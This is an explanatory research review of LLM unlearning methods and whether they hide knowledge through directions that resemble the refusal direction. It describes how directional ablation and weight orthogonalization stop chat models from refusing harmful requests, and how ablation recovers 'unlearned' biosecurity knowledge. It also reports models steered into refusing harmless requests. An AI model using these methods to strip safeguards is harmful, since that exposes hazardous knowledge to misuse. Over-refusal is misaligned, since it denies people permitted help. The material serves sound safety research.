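# Does unlearning teach a language model to refuse? Suppression directions and their resemblance to refusal

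## Refusal, unlearning and directions in activation space

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned. For large language models, that part may be a private person's details, the text of a novel, or facts that would help somebody build a weapon. Developers mostly guard against misuse of dangerous facts by training the model to refuse. But a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and people keep finding ways around refusals. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed unlearning as a stronger safeguard, reasoning that a model without the hazardous knowledge cannot reveal it, even after somebody gets past its refusals.

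Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only obscures it, as refusal training does. Other researchers had already traced refusal in chat models to a single direction in the models' internal activations. If unlearning also works by adding a direction, researchers can remove that direction to see what knowledge returns, and compare it with the direction behind refusal.

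### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces it. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. One layer's work comes to two additions:

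x̃ = x + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Here x is the vector of token i. Attention (Attn) brings in information from the tokens up to and including i, and the MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers until something cancels it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that the models write features into low-rank subspaces of the stream, each using a few of the thousands of available directions, and that later layers read the features from those subspaces.

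A direction in activation space is a vector r of length one. The dot product r·x, called the projection of x onto r, measures how strongly the direction is present in an activation x. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts such as truth, sentiment or the language of a text as directions. The claim that a behaviour depends on a direction is stronger, because the projection may track some property of the prompt perfectly even if no later layer uses it. To show dependence, a researcher has to change the projection, leave the rest of the vector alone, and observe that the behaviour changes.

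### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran such a test for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They used 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had used ordinary fine-tuning to instill refusal and others had used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, so the result does not depend on a single training method.

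The researchers drew harmful instructions from four published collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. They used only 128 of each to compute directions and 32 of each to choose among them, and filtered both sets so that neither overlapped with the final test prompts.

They then computed a difference in means. They ran the model on every prompt and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply. For each layer and each of these token positions, they averaged the activations over the harmful prompts and subtracted the average over the harmless prompts. Averaging tends to remove the peculiarities of single prompts, leaving what separates the two sets. The direction of the resulting vector is the line along which the two averages differ, and its length is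 the distance between them.

This gives one candidate for each pairing of layer and position, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens would have 160. Arditi and colleagues scored each candidate on the validation prompts. A good candidate had to stop refusals of harmful requests when removed, cause refusals of harmless requests when added, and otherwise change the model's behaviour as little as possible. They kept one vector per model.

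The two prompt sets differ in harmfulness and, because the models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts, also in refusal. Averages alone cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. The selection step links the chosen vector to refusal by scoring candidates on their effect, and the final tests show whether that effect carries over to new prompts.

### Removing a direction and adding one

The operation that stops refusals is directional ablation, which subtracts from an activation whatever part of it lies along r:

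x' = x − (r·x)r

An example with two numbers instead of thousands shows how this works. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let x = (5, 5). The projection of x onto r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7r from x gives x' = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The projection of x' onto r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the subtraction has removed the part of x along r and left the part at right angles to r unchanged.

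Unlike ablation, steering adds the same vector v to every activation: x' = x + v. With v = −7r, steering happens to give the same result as ablation for x = (5, 5). For x = (1, 1), whose projection is only 1.4, the results differ. Ablation subtracts 1.4r and leaves (0.16, −0.12). Steering still subtracts 7r and gives (−3.2, −4.6), whose projection is −5.6, a value the model may never produce by itself.

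Ablation cannot overshoot in this way, but it sets the projection to zero, which may not have been its value before training. Suppose a model has an average projection of 3 on biology questions and later training raises it to 7. Ablation removes the original 3 along with the added 4. If the original 3 served a useful function, the model loses that function too.

Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position, so that no later layer could write it back. They tested this on the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and scored the replies both by searching for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by using Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The chat models refused nearly all the requests without intervention, but after ablation they refused less often and gave unsafe replies.

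In the converse test, Arditi and colleagues steered the models by adding the full difference-in-means vector while the models answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. They added it at every token position, but only at the layer it came from. The models began to refuse these instructions too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, which it is in the sense of these two tests.

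Ablation can also be made permanent by editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it no longer writes along r. Arditi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to correcting activations while the model runs, and several later papers call either method orthogonalization. In a second evaluation, they tested the edited models on 159 requests from the HarmBench collection, and the results were less uniform. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of the requests, up from 7.0% before the edit. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% without its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) but only 22.6% with it. The larger Llama-2 models also complied more often without the prompt than with it, at 61.0% against 6.9% for the 13B model and 62.9% against 4.4% for the 70B model. Removing one direction therefore did not disable refusal equally in every model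 and setting. Later work finds that more than one direction is involved, according to both *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) and the literature review in *Minionese* (2026).

Arditi and colleagues took the difference between the mean activations for two sets of prompts in one model. Łucki and colleagues used the same method to compare a model before and after unlearning. They ran the forget-set questions through both versions and took the difference of the mean activations at each layer, which gave the direction in which the training had moved the model. They call these vectors refusal directions, but the calculation does not involve refusals of harmful requests, so it does not justify the name. A more neutral term is suppression direction, meaning a direction that appears or grows through unlearning and reduces the output of the forgotten content when present.

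### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Unlearning uses a forget set, which holds content the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds content it should keep. Methods differ in how their training losses use the two sets. To unlearn hazardous biology, Li and colleagues built their forget set from research papers on the relevant topics. They settled on general Wikipedia text for the retain set because a retain set too close to the forget set tended to teach the unwanted material again. They did not train on the test questions because they wanted a method that removes a whole field of knowledge from a limited sample of it.

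In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write that, for safety purposes, the updated system should no longer "exhibit or retain" the knowledge in the forget corpus and should perform as before on unrelated tasks. Ceasing to exhibit knowledge is a change in output, which anyone can check by asking the model questions, while ceasing to retain it is a change inside the model. Barez and colleagues also refer to the "suppression or removal" of knowledge, as though either would be enough. Much of the disagreement about unlearning concerns the difference between the two.

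Under a stricter standard, which Łucki and colleagues describe as the gold standard of the field, the altered model should be indistinguishable from one trained from the beginning without the forget set. For a large model this is only an ideal, because retraining costs too much and nobody can search the training corpus completely for hazardous facts. It is still a useful guide to what forgetting should look like. A model that has never come across an author treats that author's name like any other unfamiliar name. It might guess, invent a biography, or say that it does not know. If an unlearned model declines questions about the forgotten authors but guesses freely about other unfamiliar names, it has learned to treat those authors differently, unlike a model that never knew them.

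Unlearning methods borrow from two kinds of declining: safety refusal, in which a model declines a request because the request is harmful, and abstention, in which it says "I don't know". Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) noted in *TOFU* that abstention makes unlearning hard to evaluate, because when a model always abstains on questions about a person, its replies don't show whether the information is gone.

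### The benchmarks and the measure

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is Li and colleagues' benchmark for hazardous knowledge. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors to dangerous information and closely related information, rather than the most dangerous information itself.

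Researchers use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, to check how much an intervention has damaged a model's other abilities. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the overall score can hide damage to particular subjects. The model's scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, the subjects closest to the unlearned material, fell heavily.

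TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, comes closer to the ideal of the never-trained model. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. A model first learns these by fine-tuning and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the invented authors appear in no other training data, the researchers can also train a model on the remaining authors alone, so that it never sees the forget set. They test whether this model and the unlearned one show the same pattern of probabilities for right and wrong answers. None of the four unlearning methods they first tried produced a match they considered satisfactory. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

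Raw accuracies from different experiments are hard to compare, because models start from different scores and lose different amounts. A ratio helps:

gap recovered = (after ablation − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

The gap recovered is 0 when ablation restores none of the accuracy lost to unlearning and 1 when it restores all of it. In one experiment by Łucki and colleagues, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 64.4% in the original model, 29.5% after unlearning, and 45.1% after they removed a direction at each layer. Ablation therefore recovered 15.6 of the 34.9 percentage points lost, or about 45% of the gap. The raw accuracy of 45.1% can understate this recovery because the original model itself scored only 64.4%.

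The ratio becomes unreliable when its denominator, the accuracy lost through unlearning, is small. With 1,273 biosecurity questions, an accuracy near 45% has an uncertainty of about 1.4 percentage points from chance alone, which corresponds to about 4 percentage points of gap recovered. Zephyr-7B knows less about cybersecurity before unlearning (44.0% accuracy, falling to 28.2% in Li and colleagues' experiment), so similar noise affects the ratio more. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biosecurity for this reason.

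The WMDP evaluator usually compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters and takes the most probable as the model's answer, so it cannot detect a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two ordinary chat models that had not undergone unlearning. They asked the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, the models refused a substantial share of the questions. With the options, they almost never refused, even when they could generate any token, and they were about as accurate on the questions they had refused without options as on the rest. Llama's activations showed a matching change. On questions that it mostly refused without options, the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction was about 0.11. Adding the options reduced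 it to about 0.035, close to the value for harmless prompts. The Qwen measurements were too noisy to provide much evidence. Removing the refusal direction barely changed which letters the models chose.

Ordinary refusal does not lower a WMDP score, because a model can refuse to discuss a subject and still answer multiple-choice questions about it correctly.

### Three claims to keep apart

When removing a direction from an unlearned model raises its accuracy, researchers may conclude that the knowledge is still present, that one or a few directions suppress it, or that those directions are the same ones that produce refusal. Each conclusion is stronger than the one before it and needs its own evidence.

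If an intervention restores correct answers that it could not have supplied, the model still has the knowledge. Ablation fits this description well because it involves no training or weight changes, and one vector per layer, the same for every question, cannot hold the answers to more than a thousand questions. Łucki and colleagues similarly consider unlearning to have failed if anyone can recover significant accuracy without updating the weights, or by updating them on data almost unrelated to the forgotten subject. TOFU allows a further control, since the same ablation should restore nothing in the model that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

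Failure to restore answers is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues worried that their unlearned models might keep the knowledge and merely refuse to answer, so they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct option from the activations at each layer. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and they concluded that their method does not just mask the information. But a probe can only use what the model has computed for that question. If unlearning disrupts the layers that would look up a fact, the fact never reaches the residual stream, and the probe fails even though the weights still encode the fact.

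How well an experiment supports the claim that one or a few directions hide the knowledge depends on the number of directions removed and on the controls. Removing one direction throughout a model is a smaller intervention than removing a different one at each layer, which can mean 32 vectors in a 32-layer model. In a convincing result, removing a few directions would recover a large gap, removing the same number of random directions would recover little or nothing, and the MMLU score would hardly change. The evidence would be stronger still if adding the direction to the original model, as in the refusal study, made the model lose the forget-set answers but keep the rest. A partial recovery, such as the 45% above, has several possible explanations: the remaining knowledge may be gone, other directions may hide it, or the ablation may have damaged something the model needs.

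None of this would yet connect the hiding with refusal. A direction can block knowledge by flooding the layers that would retrieve it with noise, and removing the noise would then restore the answers just as removing a refusal direction restores compliance. Successful ablation in both cases therefore doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. Testing whether the same directions produce refusal requires a refusal direction from an independent source, such as the kind of harmful and harmless prompts that Arditi and colleagues used, preferably run through the model as it was before unlearning. Researchers could then remove that direction from the unlearned model and measure how much of the gap this closes, compared with removing the suppression direction. If the claim is right, removing the suppression direction should also stop the model from refusing harmful requests unrelated to the forgotten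 subject.

Cosine similarity is weaker support than either of these tests. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in size, so a cosine of 0.2 between a suppression direction and the refusal direction would be far beyond chance, but the refusal direction would still account for only 4% of the suppression direction's squared length. The result of Epifantsev and colleagues complicates the removal test. Removing the refusal direction from an ordinary model does not affect its choice of answer letters, so if removing it from an unlearned model raised WMDP accuracy, the rise would be hard to attribute to a general effect of the ablation. If accuracy did not rise, the refusal direction might still suppress the knowledge in open-ended answers, where refusal normally operates, and only open-ended questions could settle that.

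## What the training objectives reward

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model to lower a loss, a number computed from its behaviour on the forget and retain sets. The losses for gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO and NPO depend only on how probable the model makes certain replies, so a model that blocks an answer shortly before the output can reach the same loss as one that no longer stores the answer. RMU's loss acts on activations instead.

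### Gradient ascent and the retain term

Take a forget-set question with a known true answer. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and q the probability that the original model gave it. If the answer has several tokens, p and q are products over its tokens. Ordinary training makes −log p smaller. Gradient ascent flips the sign:

L_GA = average of log p over the forget set

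In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain the usual rationale, which is that the original training lowered −log p on these data, so raising it again should roughly undo that training. The first steps may do so, but log p has no lower limit, so the loss keeps falling as p approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a simple linear classifier, the gradient does not shrink once the answer has become improbable, so every further step moves the model by about the same amount. On TOFU, the model's general ability soon collapsed and it wrote gibberish. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a proof by Garg and colleagues that gradient ascent causes a similar instability in transformer MLP layers, making weights and gradients grow without bound.

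Developers usually add a retain term to limit the damage. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of unlearning methods, give the resulting loss, gradient difference, as

L_GD = L_GA + λ × (average of −log p over the retain set)

where λ sets the strength of the retain term. A common variant replaces that term with a penalty for any change in the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set.

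The combined loss is low when forget-set answers are improbable and retain-set answers are as probable as before. Either erasing the forget-set facts or adding a gate would achieve this. A gate is a mechanism that detects forget-set questions and changes the output only for them.

A gate could be as simple as one fixed vector added to the last activation on every forget-set question. A language model gives every possible next token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose the original model gives the true answer's first token a probability of 0.9 and the opening token of a refusal 0.001. Adding 12 to the refusal token's logit multiplies its exponentiated logit by e¹², about 163,000. After the division, the true token's probability drops to about 0.0055, and its logarithm goes from −0.1 to −5.2.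 The fixed vector could have roughly this effect without altering any stored fact, and subtracting it would restore the probability of 0.9.

### DPO with refusal targets

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers ordinarily use to teach chat models better replies, trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. To unlearn with it, researchers make the true answer the rejected reply and a refusal or an "I don't know" the preferred one. If p_r and q_r are the current and original probabilities of the preferred reply, the loss is

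L_DPO = −(1/β) × average of log σ(β log(p_r/q_r) − β log(p/q))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1 as t grows, and β is a positive constant that controls how soon the loss levels off.

Łucki and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from the WMDP documents. For a hazardous question, the preferred reply was one of 80 refusal strings, picked at random, and the rejected reply was the full text of the correct option. For retain-set questions, they swapped the two replies so the model would not learn to refuse everything. Half the training data came from the hazardous questions, a quarter from the retain questions and a quarter from general conversations. They regard this as ordinary safety training restricted to the unlearning topics, and use it as the baseline for judging whether unlearning does anything more.

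The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when the refusal becomes less likely. If the refusal becomes half as probable and the true answer a thousand times less probable, the difference is −0.7 + 6.9 = 6.2, and the loss goes down. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes more generally that DPO guarantees only a relative gain for the preferred reply, and that a reply outside the pair can become more likely instead. In practice, DPO seems to cause too much refusal rather than too little. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with DPO on TOFU answered "I don't know" even to commonsense questions.

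A simpler method fine-tunes the model to answer each forget-set question with "I don't know" by minimizing −log p_r. The true answer does not appear in this loss, so its probability falls only because the probabilities of all replies sum to one.

### NPO and its weight

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to avoid the collapse of gradient ascent. A forget set, they reasoned, supplies rejected replies and no preferred ones. They therefore dropped the preferred reply's term, β log(p_r/q_r), from the DPO loss and doubled the scale:

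L_NPO = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(p/q)) = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/q)^β)

The second form follows because σ(−t) = 1/(1 + e^t), and with t = β log(p/q), e^t is (p/q)^β.

How hard this loss pushes on one answer depends on its gradient. Write u for (p/q)^β. Since q is fixed, the gradient of u is βu times the gradient of log p. The gradient of log(1 + u) is the gradient of u divided by 1 + u. Multiplying by 2/β cancels the β and leaves

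gradient of L_NPO = 2u/(1 + u) × gradient of log p = 2p^β/(p^β + q^β) × gradient of log p

The gradient of log p is what gradient ascent uses, so NPO is gradient ascent with an adaptive weight on each answer. At the start p equals q and the weight is 1. As p falls, the weight falls too, at a rate that depends heavily on β:

| p/q | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
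| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000002 | 0.40 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | almost 0 | 0.02 |

With β = 1 and p/q = 0.01, the weight is 2 × 0.01/1.01, or about 0.02. Training on that answer nearly stops once it is a hundred times less probable than before, regardless of what the model still stores. In real runs, this slowdown often comes later. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) follows earlier protocols in setting β to 0.1, and at that value the weight reaches 0.02 only when p has fallen by a factor of 10²⁰. Because p is the probability of the whole answer, it falls that far if each token of a 20-token answer becomes ten times less probable.

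As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO then becomes gradient ascent. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) confirms in training runs that NPO behaves more like gradient ascent as β decreases. Zhang and colleagues also prove, for logistic regression on nearly unrelated examples, that the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

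This shrinking weight makes NPO less damaging to the rest of the model, but it depends only on p and q, so erasing a fact and blocking it shrink the weight equally if they lower p by the same amount. Gradient ascent has no such weight, but its extra steps don't target the stored fact either. Once p is tiny, they change whichever parameters lower log p fastest, and the collapse on TOFU suggests that these include many parameters that the model's other abilities depend on.

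### Gates that the test scores rule out

A gate that only makes refusal more likely would satisfy the losses, but it would do badly on the two main benchmarks. WMDP scoring uses only the four answer letters, so raising the logit of a refusal token would leave accuracy unchanged. Łucki and colleagues' DPO model nevertheless dropped to 27.9% on the biosecurity questions, close to guessing. To cause that drop, a gate must either favour one letter regardless of the question or act in earlier layers, before the model has computed the answer.

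TOFU gives a similar result for NPO. It compares the unlearned model with the never-trained model using the ratio between the probabilities of right and wrong answers. A gate that only favours refusal would lower both probabilities in similar proportion, so the ratio would stay near its original value and the model would fail the test. When Zhang and colleagues made a model forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. Refusal added only at the output cannot explain that result, but a gate in earlier layers could, if it kept the stored facts from reaching the layers that rank the answers. Because the test uses only output probabilities, it cannot distinguish such a gate from erasure.

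NPO also does not determine where the lost probability goes. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "the French capital, Paris" 0.3, and everything else 0.1. If training removes only the first reply and the others keep their proportions, the paraphrase's probability rises to 0.75. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports such a shift under NPO and calls it the squeezing effect. Probability stayed in likely paraphrases, and the model's replies remained closer in meaning to the forgotten answers than a retrained model's replies were. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses the same effect for gradient ascent in a simplified model that replaces the network below the output layer with a single trainable vector.

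In Zhang and colleagues' examples, by contrast, NPO with a retain term gave fluent sentences in the expected form with the wrong facts. The two accounts differ on how much of the content survives, but in both the model answers the question rather than declining.

### Refusal as a target and refusal as a finding

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, sort the methods that researchers call unlearning by their primary aim. They class gradient ascent and NPO as "output likelihood suppression", and fine-tuning on "I don't know" and DPO on refusal templates as "behavioral refusal". They would reserve the word unlearning for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the forget set. Ren and colleagues also sort by intention, but they place gradient ascent and NPO among methods meant to remove knowledge, and rejection fine-tuning among those meant only to suppress it. Yoon and colleagues'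 grouping is more useful for the question of refusal, because the losses of gradient ascent and NPO contain no term for removal, whatever their designers intended.

When DPO trains a model on refusals, it would be unsurprising to find a direction inside the model that separates refusing from answering. It is an open question whether the training reuses the direction that already produced safety refusals or creates another one. The answer may differ for models trained on "I don't know", since abstaining may not share a mechanism with refusing a harmful request. Gradient ascent and NPO give the model no examples of declining, so finding that their suppression works through the refusal direction would reveal something new about how training changes models.

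The choice of metric can hide this difference. Yoon and colleagues point out that many evaluations count any failure to reproduce the reference answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question gets an overlap score near zero on such a test. A model retrained without the data would sometimes guess part of the answer and score higher, so the refusing model appears to have forgotten more.

### The precedent of DPO and toxicity

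In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined whether preference training erases or bypasses a different behaviour, toxic language, in GPT2-medium, an older model with 24 layers. They analysed each MLP layer as a set of neurons, where neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The dot product of kᵢ with the residual stream determines an activation mᵢ, and the layer adds the sum of all the mᵢvᵢ to the stream. A value vector therefore affects the output only to the extent that the current text activates its neuron.

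To find the neurons involved, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations to recognize toxic comments, with 94% accuracy. They then picked the value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the final layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

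They next trained the model with DPO on pairs of non-toxic and toxic continuations. The score fell to 0.208, but the weights barely changed, with every parameter vector keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic value vectors were practically the same, but their activations had dropped. The residual stream reaching these neurons had shifted fairly consistently, out of the region where the toxic keys respond.

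Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. They still contributed to it because the activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a change by a negative number reverses its direction, so thousands of these small changes added up to the shift.

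To test whether the toxic vectors still worked, they multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. This returned toxicity to 0.458 without affecting the model's fluency. They concluded from the unchanged vectors, the lower activations and this reversal that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text and left it in place. The reversal is the weakest part of the case, since amplifying toxic neurons should make a model more toxic whatever DPO did to it. Removing the learned shift would be a more direct test. Still, the reversal shows that the neurons had kept their function.

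The preferred replies in this experiment were ordinary continuations, not refusals. Preference training can therefore produce a suppressing shift without any examples of refusal. But toxicity is a tendency in a model's choice of words, which may be easier to suppress than one fact among many about the same subject.

### Disputes over how DPO suppresses

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, challenged the role of the toxic neurons. They repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium, the model Lee and colleagues had used, and on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They then took each model as it was before DPO, set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO, and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

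The rest came from small changes across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them wrote less along the toxic direction after DPO, and the others wrote more. Many of the neurons that reduced toxicity had value vectors pointing away from the toxic direction, and DPO increased their activations. When Yang and colleagues copied the changes in all the toxicity-reducing neurons into the models from before DPO, the effect closely matched or exceeded that of DPO. They agree with Lee and colleagues that the capability survives, and describe it as "thinly masked", but they infer this from how thinly the changes are spread and did not restore the behaviour to show it.

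Changes spread over all neurons can still add up to a simple shift in the residual stream. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues subtracted a single toxicity direction from the final layer of models that had not been trained with DPO. This achieved about 50% of DPO's toxicity reduction in Mistral-7B and 94% in Gemma-2-2B, with the other two models in between. They kept the subtraction weak enough to preserve fluent text, so these shares are not upper limits. However, a first analysis of GPT-2 Medium suggested that toxicity occupies several directions, and that one neuron can reduce it along one of them while increasing it along another.

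Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, make a much stronger claim, that DPO as a whole amounts to adding one steering vector. Their argument starts from the output layer. If h is the final activation and e_w and e_l are the output embeddings of the preferred and rejected next tokens, then

log p_w − log p_l = h·(e_w − e_l)

so DPO pushes h along e_w − e_l. An earlier result in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) likewise equates one gradient step on a preference loss with steering, the learning rate being the strength. In experiments on a 7B Llama model, Raina and colleagues found that the final-layer shifts on different prompts were nearly parallel to their average, with cosines in the high 0.9s. Subtracting an averaged vector returned the model's behaviour almost to its state before DPO.

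The evidence comes from a preprint that tests one model family, and Raina and colleagues define the vector they subtract in two ways, as an average of embedding differences and as an average of activation shifts. The algebra is also narrower than the claim because, as *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, the identity concerns a single next-token comparison. For whole replies, it holds exactly only where the two replies first diverge, and it does not imply a common direction when the token pair varies between examples.

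The pairs vary less when DPO uses refusals as targets, because refusals tend to open with the same few tokens. This makes e_w nearly constant while e_l changes with the question, so the pushes on h share a component towards the refusal opening. NPO has no such shared term, because at a single token it pushes h away from the true token's embedding and towards the average embedding of the tokens the model currently expects, and both depend on the question. The algebra therefore gives a reason to expect a common direction at the output after DPO on refusals, but no reason to expect one after NPO.

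But actual training changes weights that all prompts share, over many steps and in every layer, and the losses do not determine which solution it reaches. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's pressure to stay close to the original model favours small, scattered changes over erasure. Plain gradient ascent has no such pressure, so their explanation does not apply to it. Even if training produces a gate, the gate may have many dimensions. For example, a model could block each forgotten TOFU author along a separate direction, and removing one direction would then restore the facts about only that author.

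## Ablation in models trained by representation misdirection

The losses described so far act on output probabilities and don't specify how the model should lower them. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, acts on the residual stream partway through the network. Its loss specifies the direction in which forget-set activations should move, so a suppression direction is least surprising and easiest to find in models trained with RMU.

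### The RMU loss

Before training, RMU draws a random vector u of length one and keeps it fixed. Let a be a token's activation at a chosen layer of the original model, and a' the activation of the same token in the model under training. The loss has one part for forget-set text and one for retain-set text:

L_forget = average of ||a' − c·u||²

L_retain = average of ||a' − a||²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the constant c sets how long the forget-set activations should become. Training minimizes L_forget + α × L_retain. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose c = 6.5 and α = 1200, and computed both losses at the output of layer 7. They trained only the MLP weights in layers 5, 6 and 7. Any facts stored in the rest of the 32-layer model's weights must therefore still be there, and Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

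An earlier version of the method used a direction chosen for its meaning. Li and colleagues took the activations for "You are a novice at" some hazardous subject and subtracted those for "You are an expert at" it, hoping to move the model towards a novice's knowledge. They later found that the method worked because it made the activations longer, and that random vectors of the same length worked just as well. The vector u in RMU therefore doesn't represent ignorance, refusal or any other concept.

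The forget loss asks for two changes at once. Let p be the projection of a' onto u, and b the part of a' at right angles to u. By Pythagoras,

||a' − c·u||² = (p − c)² + ||b||²

Adding u to the activation reduces the first term. Shrinking b, the rest of the activation, reduces the second, but b includes whatever the earlier layers have computed about the question. Suppose the original activation has length 2 and is at right angles to u. The loss starts at 6.5² + 2² = 46.25. Adding 6.5u reduces it to 4, a drop of 91%, and leaves b unchanged. If training mostly adds u, removing u should restore the activation, but if training also shrinks b, little will remain once u is removed.

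### Why the push ruins the output

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analysed the case in which training succeeds completely. They assume that every token of a forget-set text ends up with the activation c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error. Let g stand for all the layers after the chosen one, W for the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, and J for the matrix of derivatives of g at c·u. Then

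logits = W g(c·u + ε) ≈ W g(c·u) + W J ε

The first term is the same for every forget-set prompt, and the second is noise. If ε is normally distributed, so are the logits, with mean W g(c·u). The question no longer affects the output. If the logits of the four answer letters hardly depend on the question, the model picks nearly the same letter every time and scores about 25% on WMDP.

Dang and colleagues then argue that the model loses confidence in the tokens it generates. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, because the fixed term could strongly favour one token. They acknowledge that the later layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis, and suggest only that a larger c could make the logits more random.

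As evidence of low confidence, they had Zephyr generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest logit at each step. After RMU, these values were lower and more tightly clustered. This is consistent with a loss of confidence but doesn't prove it, because a token's probability depends on the differences between logits, not on the largest logit alone.

Normalization is a simpler mechanism that probably also contributes. Zephyr, like most current transformers, rescales the residual vector to a standard length before each layer processes it. In the example above, adding 6.5u lengthens the activation from 2 to 6.8, so after rescaling the original content has 29% of its former strength. The later layers receive a weakened version of the question along with a large vector that never occurred in their training.

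The importance of length also explains why RMU works only at some layers. With c fixed at 6.5, Dang and colleagues found RMU effective at layers 3 to 10 and ineffective from layer 11 on. In the early layers, forget-set activations started out shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them towards it. In the later layers, they were already longer, and training barely changed their length. When Dang and colleagues set the target to five times each activation's original length, the method worked at most layers. At layer 7, this variant reduced Zephyr's accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU, but it also scored 1.8 points lower than ordinary RMU on MMLU.

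### Removing the push from Zephyr-7B

In July 2024, two researchers published an informal note, based on a few days of work, comparing the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B with the original. They ran a handful of hazardous prompts through both models and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The two models' activations pointed in sharply different directions from layer 8 on, and the length of the RMU model's activations jumped at that layer, as expected from the RMU loss.

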